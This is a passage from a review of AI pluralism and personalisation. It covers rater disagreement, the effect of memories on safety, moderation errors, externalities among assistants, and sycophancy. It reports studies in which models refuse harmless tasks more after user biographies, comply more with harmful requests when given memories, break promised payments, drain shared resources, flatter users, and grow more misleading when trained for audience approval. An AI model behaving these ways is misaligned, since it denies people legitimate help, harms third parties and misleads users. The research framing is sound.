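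| Acts on the view | It rejects a same-sex couple's application to rent a flat | The couple may never have used the model or know that it was involved |

The definitions of pluralism don't separate a model that plays a survey respondent from one that advises a parent. Either might answer "yes" to the question about smacking, but whether that answer is acceptable depends on where it appears. *Decentralising LLM Alignment* (Peter and Devlin, 2025) contrasts a chatbot that advises voters with one that plays a character in a video game. A villain in a game can voice contempt for a minority as part of the story. When a voter asks about a party's policies, the chatbot should describe any hostile ones accurately without adopting them.

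General-purpose chatbots are harder to judge because they do all these jobs. Peter and Devlin argue that a system meant for every purpose has no standard operating conditions, so nobody can properly define or measure its harms. A request for the hostile father's speech could come from a novelist or from someone who plans to send it to his son.

Kazeev and Phan argue that a model adapted to a country where most people reject same-sex relationships must either accommodate that view or override it, with no neutral option. This is too strong when the model is only describing people's views, because it can report the majority's disapproval accurately without treating same-sex attraction as a disease. Some users will still take the lack of endorsement as a rebuke. But the argument does hold for many actions. A model that illustrates stories about families either includes same-sex couples or leaves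 them out, and one that assesses tenants either counts a couple's sexuality against them or doesn't. Similarly, Kazeev and Phan argue that an assistant that helps employers follow local hiring customs may help to keep favouritism going.

### What the surveys measure

Kazeev and Phan use survey evidence to argue that many of the people whom pluralists want to represent hold views that AI companies publicly reject. Their case is strongest on same-sex relationships. They cite surveys from 2019 to 2023 in which majorities rejected such relationships across much of the Middle East, North Africa and sub-Saharan Africa and in parts of Eurasia. They also cite a 2023 count of 67 countries that criminalise consensual same-sex activity, about a dozen of which have the death penalty for it in law or in practice.

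The estimate that well over two billion adults live with or share such views is less clear. It is the sum of the national populations of countries where a majority rejects same-sex relationships. If the sum includes everyone in those countries, it counts people who disagree with the majority. In a country where 60% reject same-sex relationships, this would overstate the number who do by two-thirds.

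UNICEF estimated in 2014 that roughly 80% of children aged 2 to 14 experience violent discipline in a given month. That is far higher than the 30% of adults who think physical punishment is necessary. The figures aren't directly comparable, because one counts children and the other adults, but they suggest that many parents use violent discipline without thinking it necessary. A model that learned from what parents do could therefore recommend it much more often than one that learned from what they believe.

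Kazeev and Phan give less evidence on domestic violence. They cite the same UNICEF report for the claim that many people accept wife-beating in certain circumstances, and they estimate the number at hundreds of millions or low billions, but they give no percentage. They add that supporters probably outnumber opponents on several such questions. The UNICEF figure doesn't show this for physical punishment, since about 70% of adults don't consider it necessary, though some of them may still find it acceptable.

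Kazeev and Phan's figures on bribery and favouritism mix what people approve of with what they see around them. In Wave 7 of the World Values Survey, which they cite in a 2022 edition, about nine in ten respondents in Iraq, Jordan, Lebanon and Egypt said that people commonly get jobs through *wasta*, or personal connections. People who lost jobs this way would give the same answer as employers who hire their relatives. Similarly, the 68% of Europeans who said in a 2023 European Commission survey that bribery and connections are often the easiest way to get certain public services may have been complaining about it.

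Another of their figures does concern approval: fewer than half of respondents in Iraq and Lebanon said that accepting a bribe at work is "never justifiable". But a person who would excuse a bribe only in an emergency falls into the same group as someone who takes bribes every week. Kazeev and Phan themselves describe these attitudes as rational adaptations to bad institutions. They also cite a 2019 report by Transparency International, an anti-corruption organisation, which found that 54% of people in Lebanon had used personal connections to get public services. Many of them might have preferred a system that didn't require connections.

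None of these questions is about what an AI system should do. A father who smacks his children may want a chatbot to help him stop, and a woman who pays bribes for permits may want to know how to get them without a bribe. Others may want the chatbot to share their views, or to press those views on everyone else, which is an external preference. Kazeev and Phan argue that people would want an AI system to be accurate and honest even when their own behaviour falls short. If they are right, the surveys show what would go wrong with a model that copied people's attitudes, but not what those people would ask a model to do.

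Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale asked English-speaking crowdworkers what they wanted from AI, but the answers are a poor guide to public opinion in Iraq or Egypt. It would be more informative to ask people in those countries what a chatbot should tell a parent who is thinking of smacking a child, and whether it should tell every parent the same thing.

### Whose feedback trains the model

A model may learn group differences from raters' judgements even if nobody mentions a political or religious view. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured how much the choice of raters matters. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Each person rated five answers for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and helpfulness, giving 27,375 ratings. All the prompts concerned gender, and the answers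 came from a model without safety filtering so that raters would see some bad ones.

Raters disagreed about 85% of the answers. Men rated them 18% less toxic than women did. Conservatives rated them about 27% higher for emotional awareness than liberals did, and Black participants rated them 44% higher on the same measure than white participants did. The percentages for group differences come from a statistical model of ordered ratings, so they probably describe differences in the odds of a higher rating rather than in the rating itself.

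Ali and colleagues fine-tuned seven small and medium-sized models on equal amounts of feedback from contrasting groups. Training on women's ratings instead of men's lowered toxicity by about 3.5 percentage points. Training on liberals' ratings instead of conservatives' raised emotional awareness by nearly 5 points, as did training on white participants' ratings instead of Black participants'.

This doesn't show that Black or conservative raters make models less considerate, because the scores came from GPT-4o-mini and reflect that model's standard of emotional awareness. Ali and colleagues report that it agreed with human experts 85% of the time, but the experts may share that standard. A model could still lose points for responses that Black participants consider emotionally aware. People within each group also disagreed a great deal. Agreement on toxicity within the groups was between 0.33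 and 0.44, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

The treatment of disagreement had a larger effect than the choice of group:

| How the researchers combined the ratings | Change in toxicity compared with no fine-tuning |
|---|---|
| Kept every rating | −0.242 |
| Averaged the ratings of each answer | −0.229 |
| Used the majority's rating | −0.158 |
| Used one person's rating | −0.146 |
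| Kept only answers on which all raters agreed | −0.039 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity about 53% more than majority voting did. Finer rating scales also reduced toxicity more, by 0.242 with a five-point scale, 0.225 with a three-point scale and 0.198 with a choice between "agree" and "disagree".

Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement contains useful information and that including more perspectives makes models safer, but their evidence supports a narrower claim. Averaging did about as well as keeping every rating, although it reduces a range of opinions to one number. The benefit may therefore come from recording how strongly people feel, which averages and finer scales partly preserve. Two of the weaker methods also had less data to learn from, because requiring full agreement excluded most of the answers and the two-point scale left out neutral ratings.

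The training also aimed to reduce whatever the raters called toxic. If most people in a population don't consider a harmful view toxic, keeping all their ratings also preserves that judgement.

### Memories, profiles and personal training

Personalisation can weaken a model's safety behaviour even when the user has expressed no harmful view. In *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks*, Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026) gave chatbots access to memories of ordinary conversations about subjects such as hobbies, work and future plans, then asked them harmful questions in eight categories, including hate speech, self-harm and financial crime. They tested five models, each with five different memory systems, and compared them with the same models without memories. An automatic judge counted the replies that gave usable help with something harmful.

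| Model | Harmful replies without memories | Harmful replies with memories, across five memory systems |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14.5% | 24.5–29.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 23.1% | 26.8–29.7% |
| Qwen3-235B | 11.8% | 19.9–24.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 8.6% | 14.0–22.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 9.0% | 21.4–30.9% |

The rate rose in all 25 combinations, by 15.8% to 243.7% of its original level. Guo and colleagues attribute this to "intent legitimation", in which harmless facts about a user make an innocent reason for a harmful request seem more likely. When they added conversations about a single theme, such as money worries or depression, harmful replies increased mainly in related categories. Adding a step that checked whether the model was wrongly using memories to justify a request reduced the problem. The memories contained no harmful preferences, so filtering out such preferences would not have helped.

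Yildirim (2026), in *Differential Harm Propensity in Personalized LLM Agents*, found nearly the opposite. He tested AI agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks in several steps, on 176 tasks in harmful and harmless versions. Some runs began with a short biography that described an ordinary office job and hobbies such as reading and travel. The biography lowered the average completion score on harmful tasks from 38.9% to 32.1% for DeepSeek 3.2 and from 51.8% to 46.9% for Gemini 3 Flash. It also made several models refuse more harmless tasks.

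Both studies included DeepSeek 3.2, so the choice of model can't fully explain the difference. The studies also measured different things, since one judged replies to questions and the other multi-step tasks. Guo and colleagues' findings about themes suggest another explanation. A memory seems to do most damage when it gives a plausible reason for the request, and a liking for films gives no reason for most harmful tasks. A safety test with a single bland profile could therefore miss failures that occur when a user's history fits a harmful request.

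*Evaluating Chinese Large Language Models* (2025) found that assigning a persona, a character for the model to adopt, fairly consistently made replies more toxic across four models. But refusals rose in DeepSeek, fell in Ernie, and rose or fell in Hunyuan depending on the persona. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) reports that placing a matching user profile just before a question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points across 14 models.

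Personalised training changes the model or its reward model instead of adding information to a prompt. *When Personalization Meets Reality* (Dong, Hu et al., 2025) compared eight ways to learn individual preferences and found that performance on safety and reasoning tests fell by up to 20%, a loss it calls a "personalization tax". The study measured this loss in reward models, so it doesn't show how often a chatbot trained with them would cause harm. It used Llama-2-7B, an old and fairly small model. Two of its three datasets contained simulated users, and the third covered only five people who compared summaries of Reddit posts.

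Fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety even when no values conflict. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) cites several earlier studies in which training on harmless data made a model less safe. One explanation is that safety training is fragile, so later training on an unrelated subject can partly undo it. So a company that fine-tunes a model on a customer's cooking questions would still need to test how it responds to dangerous requests.

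### When filters block the people they should protect

Models can also become too cautious with particular users, so someone who mentions a health condition may get less help with an ordinary task. In Yildirim's experiment, Claude Opus 4.5 refused 27.8% of harmless tasks without a user biography, 38.1% with one, and 46.0% when the biography also mentioned a mental health condition. Across the models he tested, mentioning the condition usually had a modest additional effect that was often not statistically reliable. He cautions that this effect might not come from stigma.

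Content moderation tools, which decide whether posts break a platform's rules, make similar mistakes with minority speech. *Lost in Moderation* (2025) found that commercial tools both blocked legitimate posts and missed hateful ones. The wrongly blocked posts included some in African American English, some that criticised hateful statements and some with reclaimed slurs, which members of a group use about themselves in a friendly or defiant way. A filter that reacts mainly to words can't distinguish someone who repeats an insult to condemn it from someone who means it.

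For *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026), members of the affected communities judged 300 posts containing slurs against Black people, gay people or women. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) tested eight AI systems on the same posts, four of them general-purpose language models and four built for moderation. It measured how well each system agreed with the community's majority judgement, with a negative score meaning less agreement than chance would produce. Across all the posts, the systems scored between −0.10 and 0.30. They did worst on the slur against Black people, for which nearly every score was negative.

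A moderation model called WildGuard flagged every reclaimed use as harmful. The test was somewhat unfair, because its developers designed it to check conversations with chatbots, not social media posts. The annotators also had to judge each post as if its author belonged to the group, which a moderator often doesn't know. The same words from an outsider could be an insult. Asking users to state their race or sexuality would give a filter more context but seriously intrude on their privacy.

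Explaining the difference between reclaimed and hostile uses helped some systems and made others worse. ShieldGemma, a Google moderation model, scored 0.45 for identifying reclaimed uses, and 0.64 after its policy stated that reclaimed language is not a violation. The score combines how many reclaimed uses the model finds with how often it is right. But its estimated probability of a violation fell for both kinds of post, by 0.13 on average for reclaimed uses and 0.06 for hostile ones. Much of the gain came from greater leniency overall, which increases the risk of missing real abuse.

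However, refusing more harmless requests doesn't reliably make a model safer. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) compared 21 language models and found almost no correlation between how often they refused harmless requests and how often they complied with harmful ones. Airavata refused 40.7% of the harmless requests yet complied with 11.7% of the harmful ones, while Llama-3-8B refused about 11% of the harmless requests and complied with only 0.3% of the harmful ones. A developer who adjusts a single filter may still have to trade one error for the other, as with ShieldGemma, but better training can reduce both.

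## When serving each user leaves everyone worse off

Giving each person their own AI model is the simplest way to avoid a compromise between people who want different things. Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, argues that training on pooled preferences produces a model for an "average user" who may not exist. The losses add up for people who are in the minority on several questions. If annotators split 60–40 on each of directness, formality and length, and the three preferences are unrelated, only about 22% of people would be in the majority on all three.

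Gârbacea calls personalisation a Pareto improvement, meaning that some people gain and nobody loses. The ten colleagues who share a meeting assistant show why this is plausible. When one format had to serve them all, the highest total any rule could reach was 5.5 units better than a coin flip, and it left the nine who like charts worse off. If the assistant sends charts to those nine and plain text to the colleague with the screen reader, everyone gets their first choice and the total rises to 14.5.

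Gârbacea argues that personalisation may be worth the trouble even though most users seem satisfied with today's models, because those users have nothing to compare their model with and high average satisfaction can hide the people a model serves badly. She also cites gains of 15–30% for personalised models on LaMP, a benchmark for personalised text tasks. Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2024), in *The Benefits, Risks and Bounds of Personalising the Alignment*, add that personalisation could help people with disabilities and speakers of dialects that current models handle poorly.

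The argument is convincing for tone, format and level of detail, because the user is usually the only person who reads the answer. Personalising these still harms other people slightly, since Kirk and colleagues expect separate training and data storage to use more energy, but that hardly justifies refusing someone a plain-text summary.

### Where separate models only move the conflict

Gârbacea would let models adapt to each user where the effects fall mainly on that user, as with style and emphasis, but would keep their behaviour the same for everyone where it affects other people.

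The same preference can affect only the user in one case and other people in another. Someone who likes long, detailed text can have as much of it as he wants when he reads it himself. If his assistant writes to his colleagues in the same style, they spend extra time reading.

The line matters more when an assistant acts for its user. Giving each user a separate model removes the disagreement about what one model should say, but it doesn't create more road space, appointments or flats. A navigation assistant that sends one driver down a quiet side street saves her five minutes. If every driver's assistant does the same, the street jams and its residents get the traffic.

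Suppose a clinic releases 20 appointments at eight each morning and 100 patients want one. A patient whose assistant books appointments as soon as they are released gets ahead of the others. Once all 100 patients have such an assistant, still only 20 get an appointment. If each assistant books two slots to keep its user's options open, then cancels one too late for anyone else to use it, the clinic sees only ten patients, even though every assistant did what its user preferred.

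Gârbacea's examples of areas where an assistant must behave the same way for every user are factual accuracy, safety-critical information, misinformation and content that harms third parties. A booking fits none of these, because it is accurate and lawful and does almost no damage on its own. Her general principle about external effects could cover bookings, but it would then also cover most of what an assistant does outside the conversation. The harm comes from many people doing the same thing, so checking one assistant's output will miss it. Kirk and colleagues observe more generally that individual effects become social ones as they accumulate.

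### Ten users and ten assistants

Suppose ten users each have an assistant that can take an action that benefits its user by 3 units but harms each of the nine other users by 1 unit. This harm is an externality because it falls on people who didn't choose the action.

If k of the others' assistants act, a user ends up with 3 − k when her own assistant acts and −k when it doesn't. Acting is therefore 3 units better for her whatever the others do. Economists call this a dominant strategy. The result depends on how many assistants follow it:

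| Assistants that act | Each user whose assistant acts | Each user whose assistant doesn't | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | +3 | −1 | −6 |
| 4 | 0 | −4 | −24 |
| 9 | −5 | −9 | −54 |
| 10 | −6 | – | −60 |

When four assistants act, even their users do no better than if none had acted. When all ten act, everyone ends at −6 instead of 0.

No user is malicious, so a filter for hostile preferences would remove nothing. Unlike the residents who argued over car-free streets, all ten users prefer the same outcome, the first row of the table, to the last. But each assistant chooses only its own action, so no assistant can choose between those two rows.

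A single shared model could do better here. If it had to treat all ten users alike, they would choose between acting for everyone and acting for no one, and all ten would choose the second. Standard RLHF wouldn't necessarily lead to that choice, because its raters compare individual replies, and a rater who looks only at her own result will prefer the assistant that acts. The ten users need a way to judge the policy as a whole, and they could use it with separate models too.

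**A charge** changes the choice directly. If a user has to pay 9 units, the total the others lose, whenever her assistant acts, the action is worth 3 − 9 = −6 to her and the assistant doesn't take it. Any charge above 3 would have the same effect in this case, but the size matters when users value the action differently. Suppose an emergency makes the action worth 12 to one user. She would pay the charge and still gain 3, and if the money were split equally among the other nine, each would get back the 1 unit they lost. If the charge were only 4, a user who valued the action at 5 would go ahead and gain 1 after paying, even though the action would make the others lose 9.

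A shared rule against the action also brings everyone to 0. It needs less information than a charge, because nobody has to calculate the harm, but it would stop even the user with the emergency. The rule needs enforcement, since each user still gains 3 by breaking it. If only one violation in four is detected, the penalty has to be more than 12 units for users to lose on average by breaking the rule.

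Users who meet repeatedly may not need either. Suppose that after anybody's assistant acts, all ten act in every later round. A user who breaks the truce gains 3 now and loses 6 in each round that follows. If she values each round at δ times the one before it, the truce is worth keeping when

$$3 \leq \frac{6\delta}{1-\delta}, \quad \text{or} \quad \delta \geq \tfrac{1}{3}$$

Even fairly impatient users would keep it. But everyone has to notice when somebody acts, and a threat to punish all ten users for one person's action is hard to carry out fairly.

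### Direct and social alignment

In Korinek and Balwit's terms, each of the ten assistants is directly aligned, because it pursues its operator's goals, but not socially aligned, because it ignores the harm to everyone else.

Direct alignment can fail in three ways. The operator may choose the wrong goal, convey it badly, or get a system that carries it out badly. Korinek and Balwit give the example of a phone assistant that is told to "call Jon" late at night and wakes the user's boss instead of calling the user's brother, Jonathan. A more capable assistant would avoid that mistake, but in the example of the ten users it would only find the harmful action sooner.

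In two of their other cases, a developer called Mark builds a recommendation model to maximise engagement on a social network, and it makes users more politically polarised. If Mark is dismayed, his model has failed at direct alignment, because he gave it too narrow a goal. If he knows and doesn't care, the failure is one of social alignment. The distinction therefore depends on what the operator wanted as well as on what the system did.

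It also depends on who the operator is. Korinek and Balwit use "operator" to mean whoever creates, operates and controls a system, but note that these could be different entities. With a commercial assistant, the company controls the training and the user gives the instructions. A company that ran all ten assistants could apply one rule to them all, but ten companies with one customer each would have to agree on one.

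A conscientious company might train its assistant to care about others. In the example, the assistant would stop acting once it gave each of the nine other people more than a third of the weight it gave its own user. But if the other nine assistants carried on as before, its user would end at −9 and each of theirs at −5, so she would have a good reason to switch products. The way companies measure success adds to the pressure. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) observe in *We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being* that companies optimise for each user's satisfaction or engagement and, at best, check the collective effects afterwards. Korinek and Balwit conclude that social alignment will generally need outside intervention, such as laws, taxes or social norms.

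They do not ask for every external cost to fall to zero. An AI system that creates a lot of value may be worth having even if it displaces some jobs. Society also deliberately permits some harm to others, as when a company improves its product and takes customers from a rival.

Losses caused by a price change may be offset by someone else's gains, so the total should include both. If the action in the example is to bid for a flat, the nine other bidders lose 1 unit each because the price goes up, but the seller may gain all 9. Including her gain changes the total for one action from −6 to +3. An assistant that competes hard in a market may only be moving money from one person to another, whereas the double bookings at the clinic waste appointments that somebody could have used.

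### Experiments with a shared resource

The ten-user example assumes that assistants do whatever benefits their users. Researchers have begun to test how language-model agents behave when they share a resource that can run out. In GovSim, a benchmark by Piatti and colleagues (2024), most groups of agents failed to preserve a shared fishery, pasture or similar resource.

In *Draining the Energy Commons*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) looked for the point at which serving each user starts to leave everyone worse off. They simulated four households that generate electricity by day and need it at night. Each household had its own battery and could also give energy to a shared reserve or draw on it. Four copies of the same model (GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite or Grok-4.3) made the decisions for 24 rounds. The prompt told each agent to keep its own household supplied. It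 mentioned that heavy use could reduce the reserve's future capacity for everyone, but it didn't ask the agents to protect the reserve. The agents couldn't communicate or see what the others had taken.

The reserve refilled fastest when it was half full and stopped refilling when it was empty. After using its own energy, each household still needed 2.75 kilowatt-hours a night, or 11 for all four. The researchers kept this demand the same and varied how much the reserve could replace at its fastest:

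| Most the reserve could replace per round | Average shortfall below the half-full level, across the three models |
|---|---|
| 13.75 kWh | 0% |
| 11 kWh | 0–0.5% |
| 10 kWh | 13–36% |
| 9.17 kWh | 39–58% |

In the last condition, the agents practically emptied the reserve in 29 of 30 runs. Their requests in the first 12 rounds averaged 1.21 times the most the reserve could replace. The consequences came later, with at least 93% of the emergency energy drawn from the public grid in the second half of the run.

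Those costs were modest over 24 rounds. The grid supplied an average of 17 to 40 kilowatt-hours per run, depending on the model, or about 2–4% of the households' total night-time demand. That figure leaves out any electricity the agents chose to do without. But an empty reserve can't refill by itself, so the results of a longer run would probably have been worse.

Gemini's average shortfall fell from 46% to 10% when it used more reasoning effort, but the changes for the other two models, GPT and Grok, were small and not statistically significant.

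The cause seems to differ from the one in the ten-user example. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues calculated what four purely self-interested households would do. The households kept the reserve healthy if they gave each round 95% of the weight of the one before it, but at 90% they drained it about as badly as the models did. Self-interest alone therefore doesn't explain the result. The models behaved as if they were impatient and damaged the future supply that their own instructions told them to protect, so they arguably failed at direct alignment as well as social alignment.

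Poor planning, a weak grasp of how the reserve refilled or a failure to coordinate could each have produced the same pattern, and the experiment can't distinguish between them. It also involved no real users, and the calculations used simpler strategies than the models could have used. The researchers didn't test whether letting the agents talk or setting limits would have saved the reserve.

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a more familiar version, in which agents working for different people share a limited credit for an online service. They use it up well before it renews, and every agent's task stalls, even if that agent used little. Agents that see others taking too much may also start taking more, which is sensible for each of them but makes the credit run out sooner.

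### Experiments with bargaining and trade

People whose interests conflict can often both gain from a deal, but one side may have to do its part first and trust the other to deliver. Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026), in *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, built a board game around this problem. Two agents each try to cross a four-by-four grid of red and blue squares. Each step uses up a chip of the square's colour. One agent starts with red chips and the other with blue, plus a few for the neutral start and finish squares. An agent scores 20 points for reaching the goal and 5 for each chip it has left, but scores nothing if it doesn't reach the goal.

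The agents could promise to pay for each other's future steps, but nothing forced them to keep their word. Across six models, agents failed to make 32% of the promised payments, with rates ranging from 1% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 94% for Qwen-3-30B. Some of these failures were probably not deliberate, since an agent might have run out of the right chips.

Wyse and colleagues then let the agents negotiate a contract before the game. In one version, a program carried out the agreed payments automatically, and an agent that couldn't pay scored zero. The pair's average score rose from 77% to 89% of the maximum. In another version, the agreement stayed in ordinary language and a separate model decided which steps it covered. The two versions had very different effects on boards where neither agent could finish alone:

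| Type of agreement | Games in which both agents reached the goal |
|---|---|
| Promises only | 61% |
| Contract in ordinary language | 46% |
| Contract enforced by a program | 79% |

The contracts in ordinary language covered about as many squares as the others, but agents using them did worse because they relied on the contracts too much and stopped making the extra trades they still needed. A written agreement can therefore make cooperation worse if the parties think it covers more than it does.

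Contracts enforced by a program raised the weaker agent's average score by 68% on boards where one agent could finish without help, and did not significantly change the stronger agent's. Each model played only against a copy of itself, and most played each board once, so the exact percentages may not carry over to assistants from different companies.

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) used real people and real goods. In December 2025, Claude interviewed 69 of the company's employees about what they wanted to buy and sell. Claude agents, each with a budget of $100, then traded for them in an online marketplace without consulting them again. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees exchanged the items in person. The deals' average fairness rating was close to 4, where 4 meant fair to both sides, and 46% of participants said they would pay for such a service. The participants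 were volunteers from an AI company trading with colleagues, so these results probably overstate how well the system would work among strangers.

In a hidden part of the experiment, Anthropic ran three more versions of the market for comparison. In two of the four versions, it randomly gave each person either Claude Opus 4.5, then its most capable model, or the smaller Haiku 4.5. For the same item, an Opus agent got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer than a Haiku agent, in a market where the median price was $12. One broken bicycle sold for $65 with Opus and $38 with Haiku. Yet people rated the fairness of deals by the two models almost identically, so those with the weaker agent apparently didn't notice that they were losing money.

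This has nearly the same structure as the ten-user example. A seller gains $2.68 by upgrading from Haiku to Opus, and a buyer gains $2.45. If both upgrade and the two effects add up, the price rises by only 23 cents. Suppose the better agent costs an extra $2 per deal. Each side has a reason to pay for it whatever the other does, but when both pay, their gains mostly cancel and they have spent $4 between them. The comparison isn't exact, because Opus users also completed about two more deals each, and some of those trades presumably made both sides better off.

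After accounting for the higher asking prices that aggressive sellers had set, Anthropic found that telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no significant effect on its prices. But *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) cites an experiment by Imas and colleagues (2025) in which the results of delegated negotiations varied substantially depending on who had delegated them. The type of instruction or the setting may explain why the findings differ.

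### Whether law, prices and contracts are enough

People imposed costs on each other long before AI assistants existed, and societies developed ways to manage those costs. Cities can charge drivers to enter crowded streets, and clinics can charge for missed appointments. These charges still apply when an assistant acts for the user. Korinek and Balwit similarly argue that laws binding the people and companies that operate AI systems already give those systems some social alignment indirectly. On this view, an assistant should serve its user loyally and leave the public interest to public rules, much as a lawyer does.

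The economist Ronald Coase is associated with a more optimistic argument. According to *The Coase Theorem and Ideal Exchanges* (2025), rational people will reach an efficient result by themselves if property rights are clear and bargaining costs nothing. In the ten-user example, the nine people harmed by one user's action could each offer her 0.5 units to give it up. She would receive 4.5 instead of gaining 3, and each of the nine would lose 0.5 instead of 1. If everyone made the same deal, each user would pay 4.5 and receive 4.5, so all ten would end at 0. If the nine instead had a right not to be harmed, the user would have to offer them 9 units for something worth 3 to her, so she would drop it. The action doesn't happen in either case, but who would have to pay depends on who holds the right.

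People rarely bargain like this over small matters because it isn't worth the time, but assistants could change that. Wyse and colleagues mention economists who speculate about a "Coasean singularity", in which AI agents make detailed agreements so easy to reach that many more become worthwhile. Drivers' assistants might trade a few minutes' delay for a few pence, and patients' assistants might swap appointments.

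Some evidence suggests that assistants help people find better deals. In *Choose Your Agent* (2026), 243 participants bargained in groups of three and could use an AI adviser, a coach or a delegate that acted for them. The AI's proposals created more total benefit for the group than the participants' own proposals did. However, people using the adviser or coach often changed or ignored its suggestions and returned to ordinary human trading patterns. Delegation avoided this, and the data suggested but did not firmly establish that people who delegated did better themselves. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) found that language models bargained cautiously and accepted most offers, which makes agreement easier but could also make the models easy to exploit.

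Easy negotiation is less useful when many people are involved. If one of the nine refuses to contribute his 0.5 units, the other eight still raise 4, which is enough to buy the user off. He benefits without contributing, so everybody has a reason to refuse. If four refuse, the remaining five can offer only 2.5 and the deal fails. A contract that took effect only if all ten users signed would solve this, since anyone who refused would be choosing −6 over 0. With thousands of drivers, however, a single holdout could block the contract or demand a special payment.

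*The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion in a model of companies deciding how much to automate, where each company's decision harms the others through the market for their products. Even if negotiation is free, automating remains the dominant strategy, and an agreement among all the companies does not hold because each has an incentive to break it. Enforcement can counter that incentive, as the contracts in Wyse and colleagues' game suggest. *Microeconomic Foundations of Multi-Agent Learning* (2026) reports a similar theoretical result, that agents still learning about their environment may miss the best collective outcome if nobody has property rights, but suitable payments between them can restore it.

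Groups can also protect shared resources without a market. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* points to research on fisheries, pastures and other commons that survived because their users used monitoring, enforceable quotas and penalties that rose with repeated violations. An online service could apply all three to assistants fairly easily because it can count their requests, but a city would find it harder to apply them to every navigation app on its roads.

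Cooperation among assistants can harm other people. If the assistants of ten people looking for a flat agree not to bid against each other, the ten save money at the seller's expense. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues cite market experiments in which language-model agents reached collusive outcomes without explicit instructions. Competition law exists partly to stop such agreements, so the ability to cooperate, which would save the ten users from −6, sometimes needs to be restrained.

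Existing rules may also depend on how much effort things used to take. Korinek and Balwit give the example of surveillance. When watching one person took many hours of work, governments reserved it for important targets, and a law against watching everyone would have been redundant. AI made mass surveillance easy, so a new law became necessary. Similarly, the clinic's booking system worked without a rule against double booking because few patients would spend the morning on the phone to get an appointment they didn't need. An assistant can make the extra booking without any effort from the patient.

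## Personalised answers and public disagreement

Personalised answers might leave people on different sides with fewer shared facts and arguments, a loss that would be hard to measure. In the usual account, users reward a model for agreeing with them, the model learns to agree, users' views harden or drift apart, and people lose the shared facts they need to argue productively. Anderson and colleagues warn that systems built to satisfy each user can erode this common ground and increase polarisation. Gârbacea, who favours personalisation, accepts that it can create filter bubbles, in which people mostly see material that matches their existing views.

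Researchers have measured the first two steps fairly directly. They have measured part of the third step, finding that agreeable models make people more certain that they are right in personal disputes. The loss of shared facts is still mostly an inference.

### Users reward agreement

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter its user at the expense of accuracy or good advice. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked 800 people to discuss a conflict from their own lives with an AI model for eight rounds. One version of the model endorsed users' actions about as often as commercial chatbots do, and the other didn't. People rated the sycophantic version's replies about 9% higher in quality, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. Another 804 people, who each read a prepared reply to a hypothetical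 dilemma, had the same preferences.

The raters who train models seem to share this preference. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka, 2026) cites a study by Sharma and colleagues (2024) in which human raters and the models trained on their judgements sometimes preferred a well-written reply that agreed with the user to a correct one that contradicted them.

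### Training turns a slight preference into a habit

A preference of this size matters because training can enlarge it. According to Vishwarupe and colleagues, Shapira and colleagues (2026) proved that, to a first approximation, training makes a model more sycophantic if the agreeing answers it already gives earn a higher average reward than its other answers.

Suppose a model initially agrees with a user half the time and disagrees half the time. If raters prefer the agreeing answer in 55% of comparisons, the reward gap under the Bradley–Terry model is ln(55/45), or about 0.2. With a penalty strength β of 0.1, as in the earlier streets example, the trained model agrees about 88% of the time.

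Deployed models often agree with their users. Cheng, Lee and colleagues tested 11 models and reported in *Science* in 2026 that they affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. The preprint of the study describes a harder test, which used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. Other readers had voted that each writer was in the wrong, but the models told the writers they were not at fault in 51% of cases.

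Another test used 6,560 statements about potentially harmful actions, such as deceiving someone. A typical model clearly affirmed or rejected the action in only about 1,430 of its replies. The models endorsed the action in 47% of these clear replies, which for a typical model is roughly a tenth of all the statements. Cheng and colleagues report that their findings also hold under broader definitions of agreement.

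These tests show that models are agreeable, but they don't establish that user feedback made them so. The proof and the raters' preferences make feedback a likely cause. Anderson and colleagues also point out that OpenAI had to withdraw updates that made its models too flattering. Personalisation may add to the problem, since a matching user profile made models agree too readily in the 14-model comparison described earlier.

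### Models trained to win an audience

Training for approval can also teach a model to mislead. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches for products, campaign statements for political candidates and social media posts about news stories. GPT-4o-mini played an audience of 20 people with different personalities, who compared two messages, explained their thoughts and chose one. The researchers then trained each model on the messages that most of the audience preferred. In the version of the training that also taught the models to predict the audience's thoughts, the results were:

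| Task | Model | Wins against its untrained version | Misleading messages before training | Misleading messages after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

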